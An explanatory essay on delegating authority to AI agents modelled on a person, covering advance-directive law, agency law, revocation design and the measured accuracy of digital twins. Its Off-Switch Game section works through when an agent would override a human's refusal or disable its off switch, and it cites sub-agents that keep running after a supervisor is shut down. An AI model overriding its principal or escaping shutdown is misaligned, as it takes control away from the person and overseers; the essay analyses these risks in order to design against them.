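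The clause on conduct, unlike the one on withdrawal, does not mention capacity. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *When is an advance decision to refuse treatment not binding?* therefore calls it ambiguous about whether it covers what people do after they lose capacity. Joan at 80 has dementia and swallows antibiotics that her younger self would have refused. If conduct after the loss of capacity counts, she can undo her refusal by taking a tablet, even though she could not undo it by saying so.

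In the Court of Protection's *Re PW* (2021), Mrs. W, a Jehovah's Witness, had signed an advance refusal of blood. According to Law & Religion UK's *Jehovah's Witnesses, blood transfusions and capacity* (2021), the Official Solicitor argued on her behalf that she had never withdrawn it and had attended meetings until very recently, so any inconsistency was not "clear", as the Mental Capacity Act requires it to be. After an emergency hearing, Mr. Justice Poole concluded that she lacked capacity, that the refusal was not valid and that a transfusion was in her best interests. *I think Mr Justice Poole must be wrong in his interpretation*, a post on the campaign website Dignity in Care, reports that he counted inconsistent conduct "before or after" the loss of capacity, and argues that only conduct before it should count.

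American rules vary from state to state. Gergel and Owen knew of only one state, Washington, with a law on self-binding. That law, passed in 2003, lets people consent to psychiatric treatment in advance and waive the right to refuse it. Stephenson and colleagues report that several states have elements of self-binding, including rules that make an advance statement irrevocable while its author lacks capacity. Dutch law went further from 2008 and allowed directives that did not depend on a loss of capacity, but people hardly used these directives because the safeguards were so complicated.

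A law could also let anyone withdraw, whatever their capacity. The Belgian Christian Democrats' proposal for euthanasia in dementia amounts to this, since any sign of resistance would stop the doctor. Nobody would have to argue about the patient's mental state, and if the doctor stopped by mistake, the patient would still be alive and the doctor could reconsider. But the same rule would make P's directive worthless, because he wrote it to overcome his own resistance. The right test for a withdrawal seems to depend on how much harm accepting a mistaken one would do, and on whether anyone could repair that harm.

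Somebody has to apply whichever test is chosen, and the Court of Protection's *Re AB* (2025) shows what can happen when the people already treating the patient do it. AB, a 43-year-old man, suffered severe brain damage in May 2024, about a month after apparently signing a refusal of life-sustaining treatment. His doctors first saw the document in late August. The hospital trust decided that it had no legal effect and kept treating him without asking a court to rule. The trust later accepted that it should have asked, and apologized. Its new policy requires staff who doubt an advance decision to refer the question upward rather than settle it themselves.

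### If the agent is the judge

Joan's instruction at 52 put her agent in much the same position as AB's hospital, because the agent would both carry out the plan and decide whether her objection counted. A more careful designer might tell the agent to obey her unless she is probably making a mistake. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a simple model of such an agent.

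A robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow or stop it. Its designers gave it the aim of doing what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. If the human never makes mistakes, waiting is never worse than the other two options, because she will allow good actions and stop bad ones. If the robot instead treated the off switch as a random event, it would never gain by waiting.

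Suppose the action is signing a lease on a third bakery. The agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to the lease being worth +10 to Joan and 0.2 to it being worth −20. Signing at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the agent asks Joan and she never errs, she signs only if the lease is worth +10. Refusing is worth 0, so asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Now suppose Joan errs with probability e, either refusing a good lease or accepting a bad one. The expected value of asking her is then 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e, which exceeds 4 only when e is below one third. If the agent thinks Joan errs more often than that, its estimates favor signing without asking her. This threshold falls quickly as the agent grows more confident that the lease is good.

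| Agent's confidence that the lease is good | Value of signing at once | Value of asking Joan | Highest error rate at which it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 0.98 | 9.4 | 9.8 − 10.2e | 4% |

Suppose Joan errs 5 percent of the time and has just said no. An agent that was 80 percent confident the lease was good should put the chance that she is refusing a good lease at about 17 percent, and should obey. An agent that was 98 percent confident should put the chance at about 72 percent, and should sign. Joan is equally reliable in both cases, but the more certain the agent is about what suits her, the more reason it has to treat her refusal as a mistake.

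The result does not require Joan to err equally often in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a formula in which people err more often when less is at stake. If the formula is set so that Joan wrongly refuses a good lease 27 percent of the time and wrongly accepts a bad one 12 percent of the time, asking is worth about 5.4 to the less confident agent, which is better than 4. It is worth about 7.1 to the more confident agent, which is worse than 9.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

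A machine is sometimes right to override people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. They also warn that too much confidence in its own judgment makes an agent difficult to correct, while too little makes it ineffective. Designers should therefore match the agent's uncertainty to what it knows. For a distilled agent, that means allowing for the age of its data. Nine years of messages might justify great confidence about what Joan wanted at 52 but very little about what she wants at 65.

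Better calibration would not solve the whole problem. In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide whether to go ahead. Joan's agent has such a source in her archive.

### Obeying a withdrawal without weighing it

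If the agent's estimates are accurate, overriding Joan gives her better leases on average, so the objection to overriding her has to be that the lease is hers to refuse, not that the agent makes mistakes. When the general orders a retreat, his troops don't work out how often he has been wrong, and the father in Enoch's example decides about the salt even if his daughter knows more about his heart. On this view, a revocation is an exercise of authority. It changes what the agent may do, as a signature changes who owns a house, and the agent should not assess how well it matches her preferences.

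The same arithmetic can measure what is lost by always obeying Joan. With a confidence of 0.98 and an error rate of 5 percent, always asking her yields 9.29 instead of 9.4, a trivial loss. If she errs 30 percent of the time, it yields 6.74, a substantial loss. Capable adults already accept such losses whenever others respect their bad decisions, and most would probably rather continue to. The toddler example doesn't contradict this, because the child has no authority over the car. Someone does have to decide whether Joan still has authority over her lease, which depends on her capacity, not on the merits of the lease.

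A revocation made under coercion is a harder case. Suppose Joan's agent pays her sister's rent every month. A nephew who wants the money threatens Joan, and she tells the agent to stop while he stands beside her. An agent that treats revocations as evidence of what Joan wants would keep paying, because words spoken under a threat reveal little about her wishes. An agent that simply obeys would stop the payments, as the nephew wants.

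Defenders of authority need not accept that result. If Joan was coerced, she was not freely using her power, so her revocation can be invalid for the same reason that coerced consent is. Suppose instead that she freely stops the payments in a passing rage after a quarrel with her sister, and will regret it within the week. An agent weighing evidence would have reason to discount her decision, just as it would if she had been threatened. On the authority view, only a threat would matter, so the agent must stop paying.

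The agent may be unable to tell a quarrel from a threat. Often its main clue will be that the order is out of character, and if it may infer coercion from that, it will again be overriding Joan whenever she surprises it. It would be safer for the agent to stop, say so, and alert someone Joan named in advance, who can talk to her without the nephew in the room. That person should not work for the company that runs the agent, because the company may lose a customer if the revocation stands.

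Stopping the agent can also do harm, because the rent due on Friday may go unpaid. English law addresses the most serious version of this problem by letting doctors continue life-sustaining treatment while a court considers a disputed advance decision, because they can withdraw treatment later but cannot reverse a death. Joan could set a similar rule for her agent if, at a time when nobody is pressing her, she chose a few small payments to continue for two weeks after any order to stop. This would be the modest kind of self-binding that Standing and Lawlor defend, with a fixed end and a person to hear her objection.

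The nephew could also use threats to obtain an authority rather than end one. AB's family alleged that his living will was either forged or the result of undue influence, and the court put off that dispute until it had settled whether the document would otherwise be valid. Scholten, who researches self-binding directives, recommends drafting them with a neutral party present to guard against such pressure, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Psychiatric advance directives have more advantages than disadvantages* (2023). Joan's agent should likewise require more proof before it starts or resumes acting for her than before it stops. If she could never withdraw an authority, one successful threat would bind her permanently. One survey respondent who rejected self-binding had a similar fear, writing that "my family are very controlling" and that being "committed to it forever could be daunting".

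## The view that authority must be limited, renewed and revocable at any time

On this view, Joan should limit what her agent may do, set its permission to expire soon, and keep the right to cancel it at any time, as a careful owner would with a new employee's company credit card. These limits would reduce the harm to her from a nephew's threat or a change of heart at 65.

These rules appeal largely because Joan can adopt them without settling the disputes between the other views. Nobody has to decide whether a prediction can count as her choice, because the agent's authority comes from her list, not from how accurately it predicts her. The permissions she gave at 52 rarely conflict with what she wants at 65, because by then she has either renewed them or let them lapse. The rules also limit the damage if the agent badly misjudges her, since it can order the wrong flour but can't give away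 the bakeries.

### Five conditions for a digital duplicate

In 2024 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed a "minimally viable permissibility principle", a rule for digital duplicates that most people could accept whatever moral theory they hold. They argued that some duplicates are permissible even by demanding standards, whereas the philosopher Daniel Dennett had called for a ban on what he called counterfeit people. They consider it permissible to make and use a duplicate if the person copied gives informed consent, the duplicate does at least some good, the people who deal with it know what it is, somebody takes appropriate steps against the risks, and nothing about the situation requires the real person to be present.

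The consent condition already contains much of the case for revocable authority. People have a legitimate interest in controlling copies of themselves, so Joan must know who is copying her and why, and must be able to try the duplicate and veto it before anyone else uses it. Her consent has to cover ongoing use, so she can withdraw it at any time. The company must ask again before it changes the duplicate's form or use, for example by replacing the model that her agent runs on.

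The condition about value is easy to meet. Amusing the duplicate's owner is enough, but a fraudster's profit doesn't count, because the value must be one that other people could endorse. Danaher and Nyholm require transparency because people tend to trust whatever resembles someone they know. If a doctor's duplicate tells a patient to get her affairs in order, she should know that the advice didn't come from the doctor. Presence matters too, because a man who sends a duplicate to listen to his wife every evening shows her that he doesn't care enough to listen himself.

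Danaher and Nyholm expect the condition about risk to be the hardest to satisfy. Somebody could lock a biological copy of Joan in a room, but software is as easy to copy and pass on as a music file. Expiring authority helps with part of this problem. A stolen copy of her agent might go on talking like her for years, but it could not buy anything after its power to sign expired.

The five conditions are together sufficient but not necessary, so an agent that fails one is not automatically wrong. Meeting all five also doesn't make an agent a good idea.

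In their consensus statement, *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*, Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026) recommend judging each use of a duplicate separately, because they see duplicates as tools for particular contexts, not as a general-purpose technology. Their framework starts with harm and proportionality and adds four supporting values: permission to use the information, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. These values can carry different weight in medicine than in entertainment. The statement came out of a meeting in Singapore in September 2025, according to their earlier version, *Beyond Deepfakes* (2025).

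Agreement among 23 contributors does not amount to a consensus across the field, but the group includes Nyholm and Earp, who has argued at length for the P4. Someone can evidently want doctors to consult a predictor and still reject a single permission that covers medical decisions, market research and buying flour.

### Dynamic consent

Medical researchers had a similar problem with databases that serve many studies over many years, and some developed dynamic consent in response. Participants record detailed choices through a digital system and can revise them as the research goes on, instead of signing once for everything.

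Bonagiri and colleagues extend the idea to agents. They want separate permissions for collecting data, modeling the person's mind, simulating her reactions, intervening based on a simulation, acting as her proxy, sharing with third parties, and any secondary use. Joan could then let her doctors run simulations but forbid her insurer to see the results.

Joan could suspend or revoke the agent, subject to limits such as the rights of third parties. She could object by saying that the model is out of date or that an action was unauthorized, without having to prove the model wrong. The agent would need her confirmation for important actions, and its messages would carry a label so that nobody mistook them for hers.

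Revoking an agent's authority can affect third parties, whereas leaving a medical study mostly concerns the participant and the researchers. If Joan withdraws her agent's permission to buy flour, the mill may already have turned away other customers to supply her. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that computer science has usually modeled only the user and the agent, while the law of agency also deals with third parties.

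### Whether software can be an agent in law

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains the main American rules of agency. A restatement is a scholarly summary of judge-made law that courts often follow. This one defines agency as a relationship in which two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control.

Software cannot consent to anything in this sense. DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that only a person, which includes a company, can be a principal or an agent. A program is an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. American statutes on electronic transactions use the phrase "electronic agent", but the official commentary to one of them describes such an agent as a machine and a tool. European law is similar. In *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, Rida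 (2025) describes an AI agent as a technical means of expressing somebody's will, with no legal personality.

The difference matters when the software goes wrong. Suppose Joan permits a twelve-month contract and a fault makes the program sign for twenty-four. Rida would treat this like any representative exceeding its powers, so the extra year generally wouldn't bind Joan. DeMott compares a malfunctioning program to other malfunctioning equipment, even if nobody anticipated the fault. An employer can sometimes escape liability because an employee went off on a "frolic" of their own, but a fax machine can't do that. If software is treated the same way, Joan might have more trouble escaping liability for its mistake than for an assistant's.

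Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, suggest getting around the poor fit by treating agency law as a specification, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and having engineers build software that satisfies it. They find that loyalty is one large gap in current practice. A human agent must put the principal's interests first and may not secretly profit from the job. An agent that steered Joan toward a mill because the mill paid its developer a commission would fail that standard, however well it imitated her.

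### How authority begins and ends

Actual authority is what Joan has granted. An agent has it if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has expressed that she wants the act done. This limits how far the agent can rely on prediction. If Joan once wrote to her sister that she would love a third bakery, the message may help the agent predict that she would sign a lease, but she has not told the agent to sign one.

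Instructions always leave gaps, and implied authority fills them. In Desai and Riedl's example, at 3 p.m. someone hands an assistant a document that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, though UPS would have cost $100. The assistant probably had the authority, because a reasonable person could have understood the instruction as allowing this. A narrow list for Joan's agent should therefore state prices and quantities, or the same reasoning may widen it.

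Joan can end the agent's actual authority by telling the agent, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice. The American Law Institute says she can do this "notwithstanding any agreement", so even a promise never to revoke would not preserve the authority. Defenders of self-binding want such a promise to be binding, but under the ordinary rule Joan at 65 could cancel the transfer of her bakeries.

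Authority also ends when circumstances change enough that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree. A distilled agent might be quite good at noticing this, and if it saw signs that Joan no longer wanted a third bakery, it should at least ask her before signing the lease. A designer could build the agent so that its predictions about the principal can remove its authority but not create it.

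An agent can do for Joan only what she could do herself at the time, so if she permanently loses the capacity to make contracts, the agent's authority to make them also ends once the agent has notice. As DeMott describes, this rule prevented people from appointing anyone to manage their affairs after they became incapable, which is when they would most need help. Every American jurisdiction therefore now has a statute allowing durable powers, which are written grants, made by a capable person, that survive the loss of capacity.

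Requiring all authority to be short and revocable causes a problem when someone loses capacity. If Joan's yearly renewal falls due while she is unconscious, her permission for doctors to consult the agent lapses just when they need it. She could instead sign a durable power of attorney naming her sister, who is a person in law, and let her sister consult the agent and switch it off. The authority would then outlast Joan's capacity but still be revocable.

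A few powers are irrevocable. The main kind is a power given as security, which protects someone other than the person who grants it. A lender might hold the power to sell Joan's ovens if she stops repaying a loan, and that power would be worthless if she could cancel it the day before she missed a payment. Shareholders can also give irrevocable proxies to vote their shares where legislation allows. An agent that acts purely for Joan's benefit fits neither category, so a company should not be able to make the agent's permission permanent by calling it "irrevocable" in its terms.

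### Revoked at noon, signed at five past

Apparent authority is the authority that outsiders may reasonably believe Joan granted, because of what she has said or done. It can continue after actual authority ends, and it ends only when outsiders can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still acts for her.

Suppose Joan wrote to the mill two years ago that her agent would order her flour, and she has paid every bill since. At noon on Tuesday she presses "revoke" in the company's app. At 12:05 the agent signs a twelve-month contract on the usual terms with the mill, which has not been told of the revocation.

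If the revocation reached the agent at noon, its actual authority had ended by the time it signed. The contract still binds Joan, because her own letter and payments led the mill to reasonably believe that the agent spoke for her. If the message was stuck in a queue until ten past, the agent arguably still had actual authority as well. However, the rule about notice assumes an agent who can read a message, and for software a court might look instead at when the company received it.

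| Situation at 12:05 | Actual authority | Apparent authority | Does the contract bind Joan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has the revocation; the mill knows nothing | No | Yes | Yes |
| The revocation is in a queue; the mill knows nothing | Arguably yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent has the revocation; the mill has read Joan's email about it | No | No | No |
| The agent has the revocation; the mill had only the agent's word that it acted for her | No | No | No, unless Joan carelessly let the mill believe it |

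The mill could not see Joan press the button, and she could have emailed it, though the first row may seem harsh because she did what the app told her to do. She may have a claim against the company for the loss. If the company itself agreed to act for her under her control, it could legally be her agent, with a duty to obey her instructions. Otherwise, Rida would rely on contract law and European product liability rules, which now cover software.

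Two American cases that DeMott discusses show how far apparent authority reaches. In one, a man with a Recovery Express email address agreed to buy old railcars, dismantled and removed them, and his check for $115,757.36 bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express and lost. The court reasoned that if an email address were enough to show that its user had authority to buy railcars, a night watchman could bind a company as its president does. In the other, decided in 1917, Thomas Edison's record company told its agent to hire singers only on condition that their recitals made money. The agent hired them on the normal, unconditional terms, and the company was liable because the singers had no reason to suspect a limit.

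The singers' case is the more worrying one for Joan. She may have capped her agent's orders in a settings menu, but the cap gives her little protection if the mill can't see it and the order looks normal for a bakery. The rule also appears outside American law. Trans-Lex's *Principle II.4*, from a collection of principles for international commerce, bars a principal from denying an agent's authority when the principal's own conduct led someone to believe, reasonably and in good faith, that the agent had it.

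### Permissions that outsiders can check

Several recent proposals would let the mill see the limits on the agent's authority. The European Union's new digital identity wallet can carry an attestation, a signed digital statement that another party can verify. Rida's example is an attestation that X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y. Joan's attestation could name three mills, a maximum price and an end date, though the rules that make such checks workable across Europe are being introduced only gradually.

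An end date alone would not have helped at five past twelve, because a permission valid until March 31 looks the same before and after Joan revokes it. The mill would need to consult a live register, or the permission would have to expire every few minutes unless renewed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry that ties every AI agent to an identified legal person, with software that evaluates the agent's authority each time it acts. If a check like this were quick and customary, a mill that skipped it could hardly call its belief in the agent's authority reasonable, so apparent authority would end soon after Joan revoked the permission.

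Blycha and colleagues also warn that technical authorization doesn't establish legal authority. Existing protocols can confirm that an agent holds the right credential, but not that someone validly granted it. If the nephew pressured Joan into issuing the credential, the mill's software would still accept it.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) suggests a way to give companies a reason to make an agent's authority revocable. Online platforms can currently try to shut out automated buyers. Amazon, for example, sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent passed for a human user. Under the proposal, a platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it was software, but certification would require that the user had explicitly authorized the agent and could revoke that authorization. An agent without a working way to revoke it would then lose access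 to customers' accounts.

### Revocation and sub-agents

An agent often passes parts of a job to other agents. In law, an agent may appoint a subagent only if it has authority to do so, and it is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. In software, the link between principal and subagent is easily lost. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which someone shuts down a supervising agent but the agents it launched keep running unseen. It recommends giving each agent in the chain narrower powers than the one above it, and checking authority again at every sensitive action, not just at the start of the task.

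*VERA* (2026) describes two ways that cutting off everything below a revoked agent can go wrong. Suppose Joan has an ordering agent and a bookkeeping agent. Both use the same price-checking agent, and the ordering agent also uses a freight agent run by another company. Joan revokes the ordering agent. If the software stops everything beneath it, the price checker stops too, and the bookkeeping agent can no longer work. If the software stops only agents on the vendor's own system, the freight agent keeps booking trucks.

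*VERA* proposes stopping the agents that have lost their last line of authority. If G is the whole network of delegations and e is the one Joan withdraws, the agents to stop are reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}), meaning those she could reach before the withdrawal but not after. In her case, these are the ordering agent and the freight agent. The rule assumes that one remaining authorization is enough. If Joan wanted the price checker to work only with approval from both agents above it, it would have to stop too.

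How quickly revocation takes effect also matters. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing scheme in which sub-agents lose their credentials unless the agent above them keeps proving it is still running. If Joan shut down her agent at noon and the scheme required proof every two minutes, the sub-agents would stop by about 12:02, provided the clocks and keys worked as intended. The paper's own proposal would keep authority from growing when someone copies an agent or restores it from a backup. Without this protection, two copies of an agent with a €100 limit might spend €200, or an old backup might restore a permission Joan had revoked.

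Sometimes a pause is better than a revocation. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the authority someone has delegated to an agent from the part the agent may use now. Joan could suspend purchases while she found out why the freight agent was behaving oddly, without setting up every permission again.

Some of the agent's work will already be under way when Joan revokes its authority. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) argues that after a revocation the system must deal with tasks it accepted earlier, by letting them finish, blocking them or moving them to a valid authority. An order the agent sent at 11:59 is one such task. Personal data that has reached another company is harder to recall, and stopping an agent does not delete it.

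### Approving without reading

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a three-day workshop of 30 experts in Valencia, states the main objection to repeated confirmation and renewal. People have mostly learned to click cookie banners away. Joan would probably develop the same habit if an agent asked her about every purchase, and delegating would save her little time.

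More frequent renewals can keep an outdated permission in force for longer if the person reads fewer of the notices. Suppose a permission lasts T months, and Joan reads each renewal notice carefully with probability p and otherwise approves it unread. If her wishes change at a random moment, she waits half a term on average for the next notice, plus a full term for every notice she approves without reading. The agent therefore acts on the outdated permission for an average of T(1/p − ½) months. That is six months for a yearly notice she always reads, and nine and a half months for a monthly notice she reads one time in ten. The monthly notice is better than the yearly one only if she reads it more than about 15 percent of the time.

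Jenkins and colleagues offer some replies. For sensitive decisions, the agent could require Joan to prove her identity, as a bank does, instead of tapping "yes". Fixed rules in the software could block certain actions without her approval and leave the rest to the agent. The agent could also learn what she wants and ask only when it departs from its expected path, though they consider it an open question how large a departure should prompt it to ask.

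A rule that requires an agent to ask only before unexpected actions suits an ordinary assistant better than a distilled agent. If Joan's agent has learned that she wants to expand, it will expect to sign a lease on a third bakery and won't ask her first. Because the rule catches only the agent's lapses, scheduled renewals are needed to catch changes in Joan. They can be rare if each one is worth reading.

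A yearly notice might list the largest commitments the agent made and the largest it expects to make next, and require a separate answer for each. Anything Joan left unanswered would lapse, apart from small regular payments like her sister's rent. Answering might take her ten minutes a year, and if she isn't willing to do that, she probably shouldn't let the agent sign leases.

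## How closely agents match the people they imitate, and whether those people can tell

Suppose the company tells Joan, before she signs anything, that its agents are 85 percent accurate. That could mean an agent gives the same answer as its principal 85 percent of the time, or that it matches her answers 85 percent as well as she would if asked again. The test questions may have been about politics rather than ventilators. Joan also needs to know how well a stranger would have scored, because on some questions nearly everybody gives the same answer.

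### How well families guess

Researchers usually compare agents with human surrogates, who correctly predict patients' treatment choices about 68 percent of the time. That figure comes from a 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, which they describe in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). The review covered 16 studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 hypothetical scenarios. Patients said whether they would want a treatment such as a ventilator, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin appointed under state rules.

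Pairs who had discussed the patient's wishes did no better either, though the evidence is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review that found a median agreement of 71 percent, includes a study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with markedly better predictions. But *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, cites research suggesting that such conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to admit that they don't know.

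For comparison with surrogates' 68 percent, Shalowitz and his co-authors tried a crude rule based on what most Americans say they want. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 percent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where the researchers could compare the two, surrogates, who knew the patients, did no better on average than the rule. Surrogates were right 78.4 percent of the time and the rule 78.5 percent. Both scores were higher than 68 percent, probably because these scenarios were easier.

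*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* shows how a high score can hide this. The researchers asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about treatment for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 96 percent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have been right 97.5 percent of the time. Surrogates predicted only one of the five refusals.

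A statistic called kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side says yes, kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here p is 0.96 and c is about 0.951, so kappa is 0.18. In another stroke scenario it was −0.02, slightly worse than chance.

### Agents that predict treatment choices

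Starke and Jox, who had criticized the P4, later developed their own predictor. Their Swiss proof of concept covered 1,811 people and reached an average accuracy of up to 70.6 percent. Earp and colleagues cite this as a promising early result, and its developers say it matches or exceeds typical estimates for surrogates. But the gap between the predictor and surrogates is less than three points and comes from different people answering different questions, so it doesn't show which is better. The stroke study shows how much the choice of questions matters.

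A more informative study would test an agent and a surrogate on the same patient, then test the surrogate again with the agent's help. Suppose an agent matches 16 of a man's 20 choices and his daughter matches 12. If she then sees the agent's answers and matches only 13, she has mostly ignored them, because copying them would have given her 16. Similarly, if Joan's sister makes the final decision, Joan can't tell from the agent's accuracy alone how often the decision will be the one she wanted. Her sister may have good reasons to overrule the agent, or she may just trust her own guess more.

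In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether a general language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, could learn a patient's preferences from a few earlier choices. They used 50 synthetic patients, whose answers they generated from those of real people with a history of cancer. Each question offered two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted 20 others with 70.5 percent accuracy. In a separate experiment, its accuracy was 53 percent after five examples, barely better than chance. It rose to 64 percent after ten and then leveled off.

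The same team's second experiment had better results. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, presented in May 2026, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 choices between donor kidneys made by 605 synthetic patients. It predicted a held-out choice 75.5 percent of the time from one earlier choice and 80.0 percent from five. Its stated confidence averaged about 76 and 79 respectively, close to its accuracy. That is encouraging, but the averages would match just as closely if the model reported the same confidence every time. They don't show whether it is less confident about the patients it gets wrong, which doctors need to know.

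GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may do better. The synthetic patients are a more lasting limitation. A statistical model produced their choices, so they can differ from one another only in ways it allows, and none of them can refuse a kidney because a brother died after a transplant.

### Where the 85 percent comes from

The most quoted figure in this field comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and their views on social issues. The researchers put each full transcript in a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. Then both the person and the agent answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behavior.

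The agents gave the same answer as their principals 68.85 percent of the time. Two weeks later the participants took the survey again and matched their own earlier answers 81.25 percent of the time. The researchers divided the first number by the second:

68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

This ratio is called normalized accuracy. It is useful because an agent can't be expected to predict an answer that the person herself would not repeat. But a normalized accuracy of 85 percent does not mean that the agents got 85 percent of the answers right. Earp and colleagues, arguing that a P4 is feasible, describe the result as an accuracy of about 85 percent that approaches people's own consistency over two weeks, although the 85 percent is already measured relative to that consistency.

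Park and colleagues revised the study in November 2026, using a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reporting the raw figures more prominently. They also built agents from each person's survey answers as well as the interview. The last column of the table shows each raw figure divided by the participants' own consistency, which was 79.5 percent in the revision.

| Method of predicting the survey answers | Raw accuracy | Divided by 79.5% |
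|---|---|---|
| Always give the most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Agent that has only basic demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Agent built from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Agent built from the interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |

A method that uses no information about the individual therefore gets a normalized accuracy of about 75 percent. The agents built from interviews beat that method by about ten points of raw accuracy, so they have learned something about the people they imitate, but the improvement is smaller than "85 percent" suggests. More interviewing may not add much, because raw accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent when the researchers randomly removed four-fifths of each transcript.

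The agents' 85 percent and the surrogates' 68 percent are not directly comparable, because only the agents' figure is adjusted for how often people repeat their own answers. The same adjustment would raise the surrogates' figure. If patients gave the same answer 85 percent of the time, for example, dividing 68 percent by 85 percent would give 80 percent.

The two raw figures are almost identical, but comparing them would not be fair either. The survey questions had 3.7 possible answers on average, so random guessing would be right only 27 percent of the time, while someone guessing at random whether a patient would accept or refuse a treatment would be right about half the time. The figures also come from different people, and predicting opinions about public policy is a different task from predicting decisions about life support. To find out whether agents do better than surrogates, a study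 would have to ask both the same medical questions.

### Agents facing unfamiliar questions

Some of an agent's correct answers may already be in its data. Park and colleagues estimate that, out of every ten survey questions, the interviews state the answer to about one and give some basis for inferring the answer to another four. An agent that speaks for Joan would often have less information to work from.

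*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of how well agents answer new questions. The researchers recruited people who had each already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking and economic preferences. In earlier tests, these people's digital twins had a normalized accuracy of 88 percent. The researchers invited the people to take part in 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and had the twins answer the same questions.

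The researchers scored each answer by its distance from the person's own. On a scale of 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 is off by one step out of a possible six, for an accuracy of 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. Twins given only 14 demographic facts, without the several hundred other answers, scored 0.746, which was not significantly different. The language model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

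They did help the twins tell people apart. For each outcome, the researchers calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers, where 1 would mean that the twins ranked everyone perfectly and 0 that their ranking was no better than chance. It averaged 0.20 for the full twins and 0.145 for those with only demographic facts. The team uses an example to show how correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't. Two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. If both twins answer 3, each is off by one. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still off by one, but they put the two people in the right order. Joan's agent could similarly be correct in predicting that she is more independent than most people and still be wrong about what she would choose.

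Twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views. An average accuracy score on a consent form would therefore be too high for some of the people who read it.

In a revision that answers part of this criticism, Park and colleagues tested whether an agent resembles its principal or the generic model underneath it. Agents with only demographic facts gave the same answer as the generic model 75 percent of the time and as their principal 61 percent. Agents with the interview and surveys agreed with the generic model 64 percent of the time and with their principal 73 percent. Rich data and a recent model can evidently produce an agent more like the person than like everybody else. But these were familiar kinds of survey question, while many of Peng and colleagues' studies were new. Peng's team also tried several newer models, including Gemini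 3 Pro, and none did much better.

The additional data did not help the agents predict what people did with money. Participants played five economic games for real payments, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents with the interview and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, slightly worse than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. Participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when something is at stake. Joan should therefore be wary of letting an agent negotiate her staff's wages when it has learned how she talks about generosity from three long interviews.

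A language model may not be the best tool for predicting someone's choices. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used dilemmas in which two patients need the same kidney and differ in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Language models predicted a person's choices little or no better when the prompt included examples of that person's other choices. Simple statistical models fitted to the same 20 examples did far better, with 82.44 percent accuracy when the person had to choose a patient and 76.09 percent when the person could also choose to flip a coin.

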